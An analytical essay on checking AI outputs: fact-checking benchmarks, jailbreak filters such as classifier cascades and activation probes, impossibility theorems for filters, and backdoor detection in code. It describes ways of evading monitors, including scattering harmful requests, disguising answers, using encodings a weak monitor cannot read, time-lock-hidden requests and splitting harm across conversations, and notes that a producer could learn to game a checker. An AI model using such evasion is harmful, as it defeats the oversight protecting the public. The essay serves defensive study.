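Some of the labels used to score these checkers are wrong. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking benchmarks. They used AI models to find labels that looked doubtful and had people inspect 344 of them. Of the full set, 6.7% were mislabelled and 9.1% were ambiguous. Judging one ambiguous claim required knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, which the document never explained.

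Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and rebalanced the data. If the rates did hold for LLM-AggreFact, a perfect checker would be marked wrong on the 6.7% of examples with wrong labels and on about half of the 9.1% that are ambiguous, so it would score about 89%. Label noise could then explain roughly half the gap between today's best scores and 100%.

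Label errors may also hide a real difference between small and large models. Before the labels in Seo and colleagues' data were corrected, MiniCheck, a fact-checker with 7 billion parameters, scored 73.4 and OpenAI's o1 scored 72.7. Afterwards, MiniCheck scored 81.2 and o1 scored 85.4. The corrections could favour large models, because large models selected the labels that people inspected, though Seo and colleagues left those models out of the ranking. The close scores on LLM-AggreFact are therefore weaker evidence of equal ability than they appear.

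Tests of factual recall have similar faults. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions to 1,000 after finding wrong answers, conflicting sources and near-duplicates. The original set included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded.

### Searching for evidence

Without a supplied document, the checker has to find its own evidence, which is easy if a complete register exists. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five models invented the names of software packages. Between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and the best model did no better than the best one in a 2024 study. A simple program can catch invented names by looking up each one in the package registry, but this does not show that an existing package is safe or suits the task. Similarly, Hobbs and Hinson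 mention a US case in which eight of the nine citations produced by a law firm's AI tool were fictitious. A search of court records would have revealed this, but checking that a real case supports the lawyer's argument means reading it.

Research reports are far harder to check, even for specialists. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, asked PhD-level researchers to check claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these contained a planted error, such as a misattributed citation or a conclusion that went beyond its evidence. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

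That figure mainly reflects planted errors that the specialists overlooked. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. The specialists judged 87 claims correctly, which means they missed between 33 and 56 of the errors, depending on how many of the 23 supported claims they got right.

Huang and colleagues then changed the specialists' task. An AI agent searched the literature and gave its own verdict on each claim, with evidence. When the agent disagreed with the current label, a specialist compared the two arguments and kept the stronger one. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round, 85.3% after two and 90.9% after three, with a stronger agent each time.

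The gains came from specialists correcting their mistakes after seeing an agent's correct verdict, which they did for 32 of 40 such mistakes in the first audit round. On the 23 claims where the specialists had been right and the agent was wrong, the agent misled them on only four. On another 16, both had been wrong, and the specialists corrected none, so a second look was not enough without better evidence. The audit is a good example of a witness making a claim easier to check, but the agents were trying to be right. An agent arguing for a false claim might have misled the specialists more often.

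The three audit rounds together also took less time than the initial labelling, with 34.5% of the specialists' hours compared with 65.5%. The whole benchmark still took more than 400 hours of expert work.

Automated checkers' scores varied widely on the same reports. Four older systems that compared claims with short search results scored between 52.5% and 58.5% using GPT-4.1. Accepting every claim would have scored about 59%. Huang and colleagues' system, which reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about details, scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1, 87.2% with GPT-5 and 72.5% with Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The search method therefore mattered more than the size of the model, but a larger model still helped considerably.

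With GPT-4.1, this thorough check cost $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

### Checking from memory

A model without documents or search can check only what it already knows. Haas and colleagues' 1,000 questions, which models answer from memory, are deliberately obscure, such as how many games a particular college basketball player appeared in during one season. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest scorer in 2025, got 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that were correct. Small models generally know fewer such facts. They may recognise a right answer they couldn't have supplied, as Davidson and colleagues found with invented facts, but only if their training included it.

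A checker that doesn't know the answer to a question can sometimes detect a guess by asking the producer again. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, so at least two were wrong. Karbasi and colleagues describe SelfCheckGPT, a method that relies on invented answers varying in this way. It takes more compute because it needs several responses from the producer, and it will miss errors that the producer repeats, such as a common misconception in its training data.

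### Claims that need working out

The small checkers that did well on documents did badly when they had to calculate. For example, a document might describe a baker who made 24 loaves and sold three-quarters of them at $4 each, and the claim might be that the baker earned $72. The document contains everything needed to check the claim but doesn't state the total. Rao and colleagues turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims of this kind, half of them true. Their billion-parameter checker judged 52.2% correctly and a 7-billion-parameter checker 51.3%, barely better than guessing. Adding 398 arithmetic claims and 614 scientific ones to the smaller model's training raised its score to 61.0%. A calculator would probably help more, and Rao and colleagues suggest giving small checkers simple arithmetic tools.

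Claims that combine several facts are also hard to check. On the LLM-AggreFact part of Seo and colleagues' corrected data, MiniCheck scored 82.0, and o1, given nine worked examples, scored 85.4. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data, MiniCheck scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1. Training can close some of this gap. Seo and colleagues generated 25,200 claims that each required linking facts from several documents. Adding these to an 8-billion-parameter model's training data raised its CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0 without hurting its performance elsewhere.

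Checking some claims requires repeating the work behind them. A program can check a mathematical claim that has a formal proof, but checking an experimental result usually requires another run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Without those, even a strong checker can judge only whether a reported result looks plausible.

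### What a small model can check

A model with one to ten billion parameters can usefully check whether a document supports a plainly worded claim. It can greatly reduce the number of unsupported claims that reach a reader, but it will miss many, so a text that passes the check may still contain some. Before relying on the model, developers should delete the supporting passages from some test documents and see whether its answers change.

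A small model should not be the only check on obscure facts from memory, arithmetic, or conclusions drawn from several sources. Ordinary software can check the arithmetic and look up packages and legal cases. For claims that need a search, a larger system could collect the relevant passages, and the small model could compare each claim with them. The result would then depend on the search, because an outdated or one-sided passage can still support the claim.

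Nearly all of these scores come from producers that made errors by accident. Small checkers tend to accept a claim because it repeats words from the document. Rao and colleagues found that this was the most common error on LLM-AggreFact, and that training their checker with rewards for correct verdicts made it rely on this shortcut even more. A producer trained to satisfy such a checker could learn to repeat the source's wording while changing its meaning.

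## Checking for jailbreak compliance

A jailbreak filter checks whether an exchange gives real help with a prohibited aim, such as making a biological weapon. Unlike most fact-checkers, it faces an opponent from the start, because the user can reword a request whenever the filter blocks the answer.

### Recognising a topic and judging instructions

Someone with school chemistry can usually tell that a text is about making a nerve agent, but judging whether the instructions would work takes a specialist and sometimes a laboratory.

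The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has attempted the harder judgement. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes using language models to grade AI-written laboratory protocols on a ten-point scale. A score below 5 meant that at least one essential component was missing. Researchers then tested some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the scores. Even specialists find such judgements hard. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 44% on AISI's questions about what had gone wrong in a biology experiment.

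A filter can avoid the harder judgement of whether dangerous instructions would work by blocking everything on the topic. This form of conservative checking makes the filter's job much easier than the producer's. A small model that could never write a working protocol for growing a virus can still recognise that a text describes how to grow one. The filter also shouldn't get worse just because the guarded model has learned more biology, unlike the mathematics checkers that missed more errors as producers improved.

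This hurts ordinary users, because students and vaccine researchers ask many of the same questions as attackers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the model's filters conservatively. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, and says they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, so users whose harmless requests were flagged usually got a weaker answer instead of none.

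Two months later, Anthropic relaxed its biology filter to reduce false alarms, cutting the number of biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons. AISI suggests that kinds of misuse with few legitimate counterparts are easier to defend against, because a filter can refuse the whole topic and inconvenience almost nobody. Refusing all virology requests would also block legitimate medical work.

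### Reading the answer together with the request

Anthropic's best-documented filters are its Constitutional Classifiers. The company trains them on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules for what the model may and may not help with. In the first version, from 2025, one classifier read the user's request and another read the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes its successor and tests it on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

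Further testing had exposed two weaknesses in the first version. Users could scatter a harmful request through harmless text so that the request classifier didn't recognise it. They could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the request, which the answer classifier didn't see.

Disguises also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, compared with about 25% for guessing. An attacker gains little if getting an answer past the filter ruins it. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could reduce accuracy less.

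The new version replaces the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then the answer as the model writes it, and can stop the answer partway through. Cunningham and colleagues didn't need a new training method, because the existing request classifier worked well when they also gave it the answer. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair, because a larger classifier had to read every answer.

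### A cheap first stage

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues first screen every exchange with a classifier that takes less compute to run. It passes suspicious exchanges to the more accurate classifier, which alone can refuse. Because a false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, developers can set that stage to flag far more traffic than a filter could reasonably refuse. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks only whether the content relates to biology, while Anthropic's checks for jailbreak attempts.

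Suppose the second-stage classifier costs 1 unit per exchange. The first costs about a third as much and escalates about 10% of traffic. For every 100 exchanges, the costs are:

- first stage: 100 × 1/3 = 33.3 units
- second stage: 10 × 1 = 10 units

The total is 43.3 units, compared with 100 for running the second-stage classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 33.3 of the 43.3 units, or 77%. Reducing the second stage to zero would cut the total by only 23%, so any large further reduction has to come from the first stage.

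### Reading the model's own activations

The final version makes the first stage almost free by using a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's activations. These are the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes text. At each token t, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

p = σ(w·ψ_t + b),

where ψ_t is the list of activations from all the model's layers, w contains one learned weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe only has to multiply and add. For an open model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

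Training the probe is harder than running it. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to classify an answer before it is complete. A dangerous answer and a safe one may share the same harmless opening, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues gave each token's error a weight proportional to exp(z_t/τ), where z_t is the probe's score before σ is applied and τ is a constant. Low-scoring tokens then count for very little, so the probe can rate the shared opening as harmless without much penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens to stop a single odd token from blocking an answer.

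On about 7,000 recorded attacks, the best probe missed harmful content about 1.4% of the time. This was better than the earlier first-stage classifier and almost as good as the second-stage one, a version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than either classifier, possibly because it relies more on topic. The attackers wrote these prompts to get past other defences, so the 1.4% doesn't show how well the probe would stop attacks designed to get past it.

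The probe was most useful when combined with the second-stage classifier. Their scores on the attacks were less correlated with each other than the two language-model classifiers' scores were. Averaging the probe's and second-stage classifier's scores therefore blocked more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two language-model classifiers did together. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final system uses this average, with slightly more weight on the probe.

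On real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. If the probe's own compute is counted as zero, 100 exchanges take 5.5 units of compute, compared with 43.3 for the earlier cascade. This agrees with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. The saving over the single exchange classifier was about 40-fold. A factor of three came from updating the second-stage classifier and the software that runs it, so the cascade and the probe account for the remaining factor of about 13. The saving was about 29-fold over the original pair of classifiers, which used less compute than the exchange classifier.

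### What the testers found

Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across most prohibited requests. The testers had eight questions about weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of key points drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. This list makes answers easier to check, but the filter doesn't have it during normal use. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score on more than five of the eight questions.

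| System | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic | Test queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system, which took 30 hours to find. Nobody found an attack that made the system answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Nobody found one for the two-stage cascade during the bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same could happen to the final system.

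The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the final system had been as robust as the original pair, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer systems together had eight in almost a million queries, less than half the original rate, which is firmer evidence of an improvement. But the questions, payments and guarded models also changed between tests.

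The 0.05% refusal rate is one query in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, but their own version of that system refused only 0.073%, which means much of the improvement came before the new design. The final system refuses slightly more than the cascade without a probe. Even so, it refuses very few ordinary users' queries for a filter that covers such dangerous subjects.

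These tests measure whether an answer is detailed, and AISI warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice. Some high-risk vulnerabilities may therefore be less dangerous than they look. The definition also leaves out serious failures, because an attack that got full answers to four of the eight questions wouldn't count, though an attacker might need only one answer.

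### Theorems about what a filter can miss

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no filter of this general kind can work. Their main theorem concerns filters that read only the prompt. For any program that writes innocent prompts with enough variety, there are a second program that writes adversarial prompts and a model that responds to them with harmful outputs, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

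The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The puzzle-maker picks two secret primes p and q, multiplies them to get n, chooses a number r, and asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Take p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n = 77. Someone who knows the primes can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, which is 4. The answer is then 2⁴ = 16. Someone who doesn't know them can start from 2 and square ten times, keeping only the remainder each time, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. With large primes and a large t, nobody knows a faster way without the primes, and extra computers don't help because each squaring depends on the result of the one before.

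The adversarial program uses such a puzzle to hide a request:

1. It encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key.
2. It writes an ordinary-looking prompt. Programs that generate text choose among likely next words at random, and this one uses the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of the random numbers.
3. The model works backwards from the prompt to recover those numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

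To a filter without the time to solve the puzzle, the numbers look random and the prompt looks like any other. As in the semiprime example, the prompt's producer has an advantage because it has access to secret random choices.

Two further theorems show that a filter can fail even if it runs longer than the model, for any polynomial amount of time. They assume that the model either shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key that attackers can use to encrypt requests. Another theorem shows that filters that rewrite a prompt before passing it on also fail against some models, if the hidden message can survive the edits as a robust watermark would.

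The result for output filters is stronger in one respect. For every model, Ball and colleagues construct a second model whose outputs are harmful by a standard they also construct, but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter uses more computing power than the model. Applying the standard of harm means solving a puzzle that takes exponentially longer than running the model. They suggest thinking of the standard as the real-world outcome of acting on the output.

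### Do the premises hold in practice?

The cryptographic assumption is reasonable. A large quantum computer would break the puzzle based on primes, but cryptographers have built other puzzles from a problem they expect to withstand quantum computers.

The models are the least realistic part of these proofs. Ball and colleagues call the models' behaviour "contrived and deliberately pathological". Developers don't train chatbots to recover random numbers from prompts or to spend most of their computing time on puzzles. Like Rice's theorem, these results rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but a good filter for Claude or ChatGPT could still exist. Ball and colleagues reply that cryptographers have often seen artificial-looking weaknesses lead to real attacks, and cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

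A milder version of the problem occurs without cryptography. AISI notes that an attacker and a capable model can converse in a language or encoding that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. In such cases, making the model more capable without improving the monitor makes the system easier to attack. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in a public attack competition. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into safeguards.

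The theorem about prompt filters also doesn't cover filters that read the answer. In its construction, the model decrypts the request and answers it, so a filter that reads the answer, as an exchange classifier does, may see plainly harmful text. The theorem about outputs shows that this kind of filter can fail too, but it fits jailbreaks poorly. Someone who wants weapon instructions has to be able to read them, and content hidden from every efficient program is also hidden from the user, unless the user has a key. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem about outputs is more relevant where consequences are hard to foresee, as with a long business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

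The theorems don't cover probes because the filters in the proofs have only black-box access, which means they can read the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. To answer a hidden request, the constructed model has to solve the puzzle and decrypt the request during its computation. A probe that reads this computation doesn't have to repeat it, so it can use far less computation than the model without facing the time limit on which the proof depends. The probe might still fail to recognise the request, because a hostile model could store it in a scrambled form. Probes also require access to the model's internals, so a customer or regulator who can only send prompts still has only black-box access.

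The remaining premise is that the filter runs much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend it by arguing that anyone with a trusted filter as capable as the model could use the filter instead. External classifiers fit the premise, but one of Anthropic's newer checkers doesn't. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company asks Claude to rate the safety of each conversation immediately after it responds. The checker is therefore always as capable as the producer. Because Claude has already processed the conversation, the rating takes only a short instruction and a few tokens of output.

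At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of those it rated high priority. These figures may overstate recall because they exclude any harm that the stronger classifier also missed. A more basic worry is that a user who gets the model to help may also get it to classify that help as harmless. Anthropic uses self-assessment as an additional layer, which seems right. Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

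### Harm spread over several answers

An attacker can ask for several pieces of ordinary information in separate conversations and combine them afterwards into something harmful. Even a perfect filter would approve every answer, because each one is harmless on its own. Better classifiers or probes can't fix this, since the harm comes from the combination.

Cyberattacks are an obvious case because many of their steps are also part of legitimate security work. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2025 campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into roughly thirty organisations. Scanning a network for weaknesses could be a step in such a campaign or a routine job for the network's owner.

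To catch this kind of misuse, a monitor has to look at many conversations together. If the dangerous combination is five of a user's 200 conversations, there are about 2.5 billion possible sets of five. A monitor could keep a short summary of each conversation and look for a pattern across the summaries instead of testing every set. The one-sentence explanation that self-assessment already produces could serve as this summary. But a biology student may ask for most of the same pieces over a year of study, so a monitor that links more conversations will also flag more innocent people.

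It also needs access to the conversations. Some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, so it can't compare one day's requests with the next. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a tool, released as a public test version in November 2026, that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. This doesn't help if an attacker divides the work between several accounts or several companies' models, since no single monitor has access to all of it.

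### Safeguards in late 2026

AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested up to October 2025, but finding them had become much harder. Expert testers needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Both times are for biological misuse, where developers have concentrated their defences. The same model was often much easier to break on other subjects, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Users can switch off the filters on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

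Developers can now respond quickly to attacks they know about. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Fable 5 blocks more than 99% of attempts with a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. This may not be enough to stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company notices the failed attempts and closes the account. We also can't infer much from the 99% figure about how well the classifier would handle a technique its developers haven't seen.

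Even an accurate filter can't catch jailbreaks in traffic it isn't run on. Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that software bugs could work as jailbreaks. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap, in which its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Measuring the classifiers' recall or false positives would not have revealed this.

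Misuse reports give some indication of how well the strongest safeguards are working. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none involved Fable or the equally capable Mythos models. The stricter filters may have kept attackers away, but Fable 5 came out only in June, the report covers selected cases, and the company can't report misuse it failed to detect.

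In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). More capable models need more accurate classifiers because each harmful answer that gets through can do more damage.

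## Checking code for backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden function that gives extra powers to anyone who knows its secret trigger. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, describe one in vsFTPd, a program that serves files over the internet. Attackers replaced the official download with an altered version, and for several days anyone who gave a username containing ":)" could take full control of a server running that version. Someone checking code for backdoors may therefore be reading output that the opponent wrote, whereas a jailbreak filter's opponent is the user who writes the request.

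### Backdoors and accidental flaws

The extra code in vsFTPd had no legitimate purpose, but many flaws could be either mistakes or backdoors. Suppose a function that checks login certificates accepts any certificate whose expiry date is blank. The programmer may have forgotten that case or left the gap on purpose, and the code would be the same either way. Evidence of intent usually comes from outside the code, such as who submitted the change and how they explained it.

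A checker can often ignore whether a gap was deliberate, because it needs closing either way. Intent matters more for what the team does next. After a mistake, the team can repair the function and move on, but after sabotage it should recheck everything else the same person contributed.

Anyone can check the claim that vsFTPd has a backdoor by typing the username that triggers it into a test copy, because one working example is enough to prove that a backdoor exists. Proving that a program has no backdoor means ruling out every possible trigger, and by Rice's theorem no procedure can settle that question for every program.

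Partial review is much less effective against deliberate flaws than accidental ones, because an attacker can choose where to put the flaw. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and reviewers examine 9,500 of them thoroughly. An accidental flaw that is equally likely to be in any function has a 5% chance of being in one they skipped. If a saboteur who knows the reviewers' habits placed the flaw, that chance could be close to 100%.

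### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that thousands of other projects use. In early 2024 two of its releases contained a backdoor that affected OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers. Andres Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, discovered it without reviewing XZ's code.

In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explains that over several weeks he had noticed logins using a lot of processor time and errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks for memory problems. A failed login took 0.8 seconds on an affected machine, compared with 0.3 seconds normally. The backdoor was slow because it searched through the login program's internal tables as the program started. Freund compared runs with and without the backdoor active and traced the difference to XZ.

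Reading every line of source code in the public repository would not have revealed the whole backdoor. One part was only in the packages that users downloaded. Most of the rest was in the repository, in files that looked like test data and that nobody could read as code. Freund pointed out that no test in the first affected release used these files. A simple program could have listed unused test files, or differences between the packages and the repository, though both lists would probably have included many harmless items.

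Reviewers also trusted the wrong contributor. After the first release caused Valgrind errors, the second included changes to work around them. Freund thought the contributor responsible was probably involved in the attack, because they had discussed these "fixes" on several mailing lists. He inferred intent from weeks of activity and messages, which a monitor that reads one change at a time would not have.

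The case shows how much easier it is to confirm a backdoor than to find one. When Freund published his report, he had not yet worked out what the backdoor checked for before letting someone in, but the slow logins and the trace were enough for him to urge everyone to upgrade and for the software company Red Hat to register the vulnerability. A faster backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer. We also can't infer from one famous case how often code review works, since nobody can count the backdoors that remain undiscovered.

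### What tests, static analysis and proofs establish

A test shows what a program does on one input. Fuzzing is automated testing that runs a program on a huge number of varied inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. It usually checks for crashes, so it can trigger a backdoor without reporting it if the backdoor doesn't crash the program.

Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool called Lily to fix this. While it fuzzes a new version of a program, Lily records the kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input causes a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't make on the same input. For vsFTPd, this narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven. Lily also gave the reviewer the triggering input as a witness.

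The researchers planted known backdoors in 13 commits (single sets of changes) and 50 full releases, and gave Lily ten minutes per run. It caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on commits and 83% on releases, with false-positive rates of 0.2% and 4.3%. If one commit in 10,000 contained a backdoor, Lily would raise about 22 false alarms for every backdoor it caught. That number is manageable because each report points to fewer than a dozen lines.

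But Lily can only detect what the fuzzer triggers. In a sample of commits, fuzzing reached on average about 32% of the reachable code, mainly because the projects' test set-ups were incomplete. Kokkonis and colleagues say there are "no hard guarantees". Fuzzing is also unlikely to trigger a backdoor that first checks for a cryptographic secret, as the one in XZ did.

Static analysis examines code without running it. Many tools look for known patterns of error, so a clean result means only that the tool found none of those patterns. Others guarantee that a whole class of errors is absent. For example, Rust, a memory-safe programming language, prevents most errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. Such guarantees are useful but leave many vulnerabilities uncovered. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool that runs in billions of devices,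 counts 81 vulnerabilities that his team confirmed in 2026. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them. A backdoor doesn't need a memory error, since it can misuse ordinary operations such as opening a network connection.

Formal verification can prove that a program does what people want on every input, but only if the specification covers everything they want. Suppose the specification for a sorting program says only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. Requiring the output to contain exactly the same items as the input would rule out that program, but would still allow one that sends a copy of the list to a stranger.

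To exclude backdoors, a specification has to limit everything the program may do, as well as state what it must do. A rule that no vsFTPd login may succeed without the right password would have missed the backdoor, which opened a separate connection without a successful login. A proof about the code in a repository also doesn't cover anything that someone adds to the download, as happened with XZ.

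Writing a complete specification is realistic for a small component with a fixed job, such as an encryption routine. A complete specification for a web browser could be as long as the program and contain as many mistakes.

### Models that look for flaws

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, one of the first AI code critics, partly on code in which people had deliberately inserted bugs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reported that, for naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human-written critiques 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

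Today's models find far more flaws, but many still have trouble recognising sound code. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports a test by AISLE, a company that builds AI security systems. AISLE gave eight small or cheap models a function from the FreeBSD operating system containing a serious flaw that Anthropic's Mythos model had found, and all eight detected it. It then tested six models three times each on the original function and on a repaired version. The models flagged the original in all 18 runs but also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18, so their detection rate alone greatly overstates how well they check code.

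An 8-billion-parameter model did even worse in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026). After training on vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones, it flagged 97% of new vulnerable functions and 94% of the repaired versions of those functions. It had apparently learned what vulnerable code tends to look like, but not what makes it vulnerable. Models trained to reason explicitly were more stable but missed considerably more flaws. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also found high recall and many false alarms in two 8-billion-parameter models without special training.

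Frontier models do better, but not well enough to check every function in a large program unaided. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), their false-positive rates on single functions ranged from 15% to 46%. Even at 15%, a monitor would flag 1,500 of every 10,000 sound functions. A model specialised in security had a false-positive rate of 9.7% and the best overall score, but the paper argues for specialised models, which may have biased that result.

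Text around the code can also change a model's verdict. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) kept the code fixed and varied only the accompanying text. Recall and the false-positive rate rose and fell together, so the text changed how often models flagged code but did not make them better at telling flawed code from sound code. Three commercial review tools give the model the contributor's text without separating it from the code, so an adversarial contributor could influence the review. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cites a study in which removing misleading text restored detection, while warning the model about it did not. A monitor should probably judge the code before seeing the contributor's description.

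Requiring a witness, such as a working attack, makes false alarms less of a problem. But the security company Semgrep notes in its post *Needles and haystacks* that a team that ignored every report without a witness would also discard real flaws that the model couldn't exploit.

### How much the checker's size matters

A model's size seems to matter most when it has to search a whole program. In Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, models without access to the source code searched compiled programs of about 40 megabytes for backdoors that researchers had planted. Anthropic's smallest 4.5-generation model, Haiku, found 11% of the backdoors, the mid-sized Sonnet found 26%, and the largest, Opus, found 37%.

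Two newer models found 49% of the backdoors, but one of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, also raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false alarms when set to reason for longer, but only 9% on its ordinary setting. The time a model spends checking can therefore matter as much as its size. These results are from early 2026, so current models may well do better. Small differences between models mean little because the benchmark has only 33 tasks.

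When someone has already isolated the relevant code, a model's size is a poorer guide to how well it will check that code. AISLE also tested models on a subtle flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that required reasoning about how very large numbers wrap around to negative ones. GPT-OSS-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at a time, explained the whole flaw. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, did not explain all of it, and a 32-billion-parameter model labelled the code robust. GPT-OSS-120b was also the only model to pass every test on the repaired FreeBSD function.

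AISLE concludes that many cheap models searching everywhere can beat one expensive model that has to guess where to look. Its experiments don't test this, because the researchers had already chosen which functions the models would check. A comment in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares the experiments to telling a needle from a single straw, when the real task is to find the needle in a haystack. A small model would be more useful for a second opinion on code that another tool has selected, but only if it can recognise sound code.

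Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones. *Counting the Bandages* cites evidence that using planted flaws can make detection rates look too high. A capable saboteur may hide flaws better than the researchers who build a benchmark. In Engels and colleagues' backdoor game, greater general ability helped producers more than it helped checkers.

### More code than people can review

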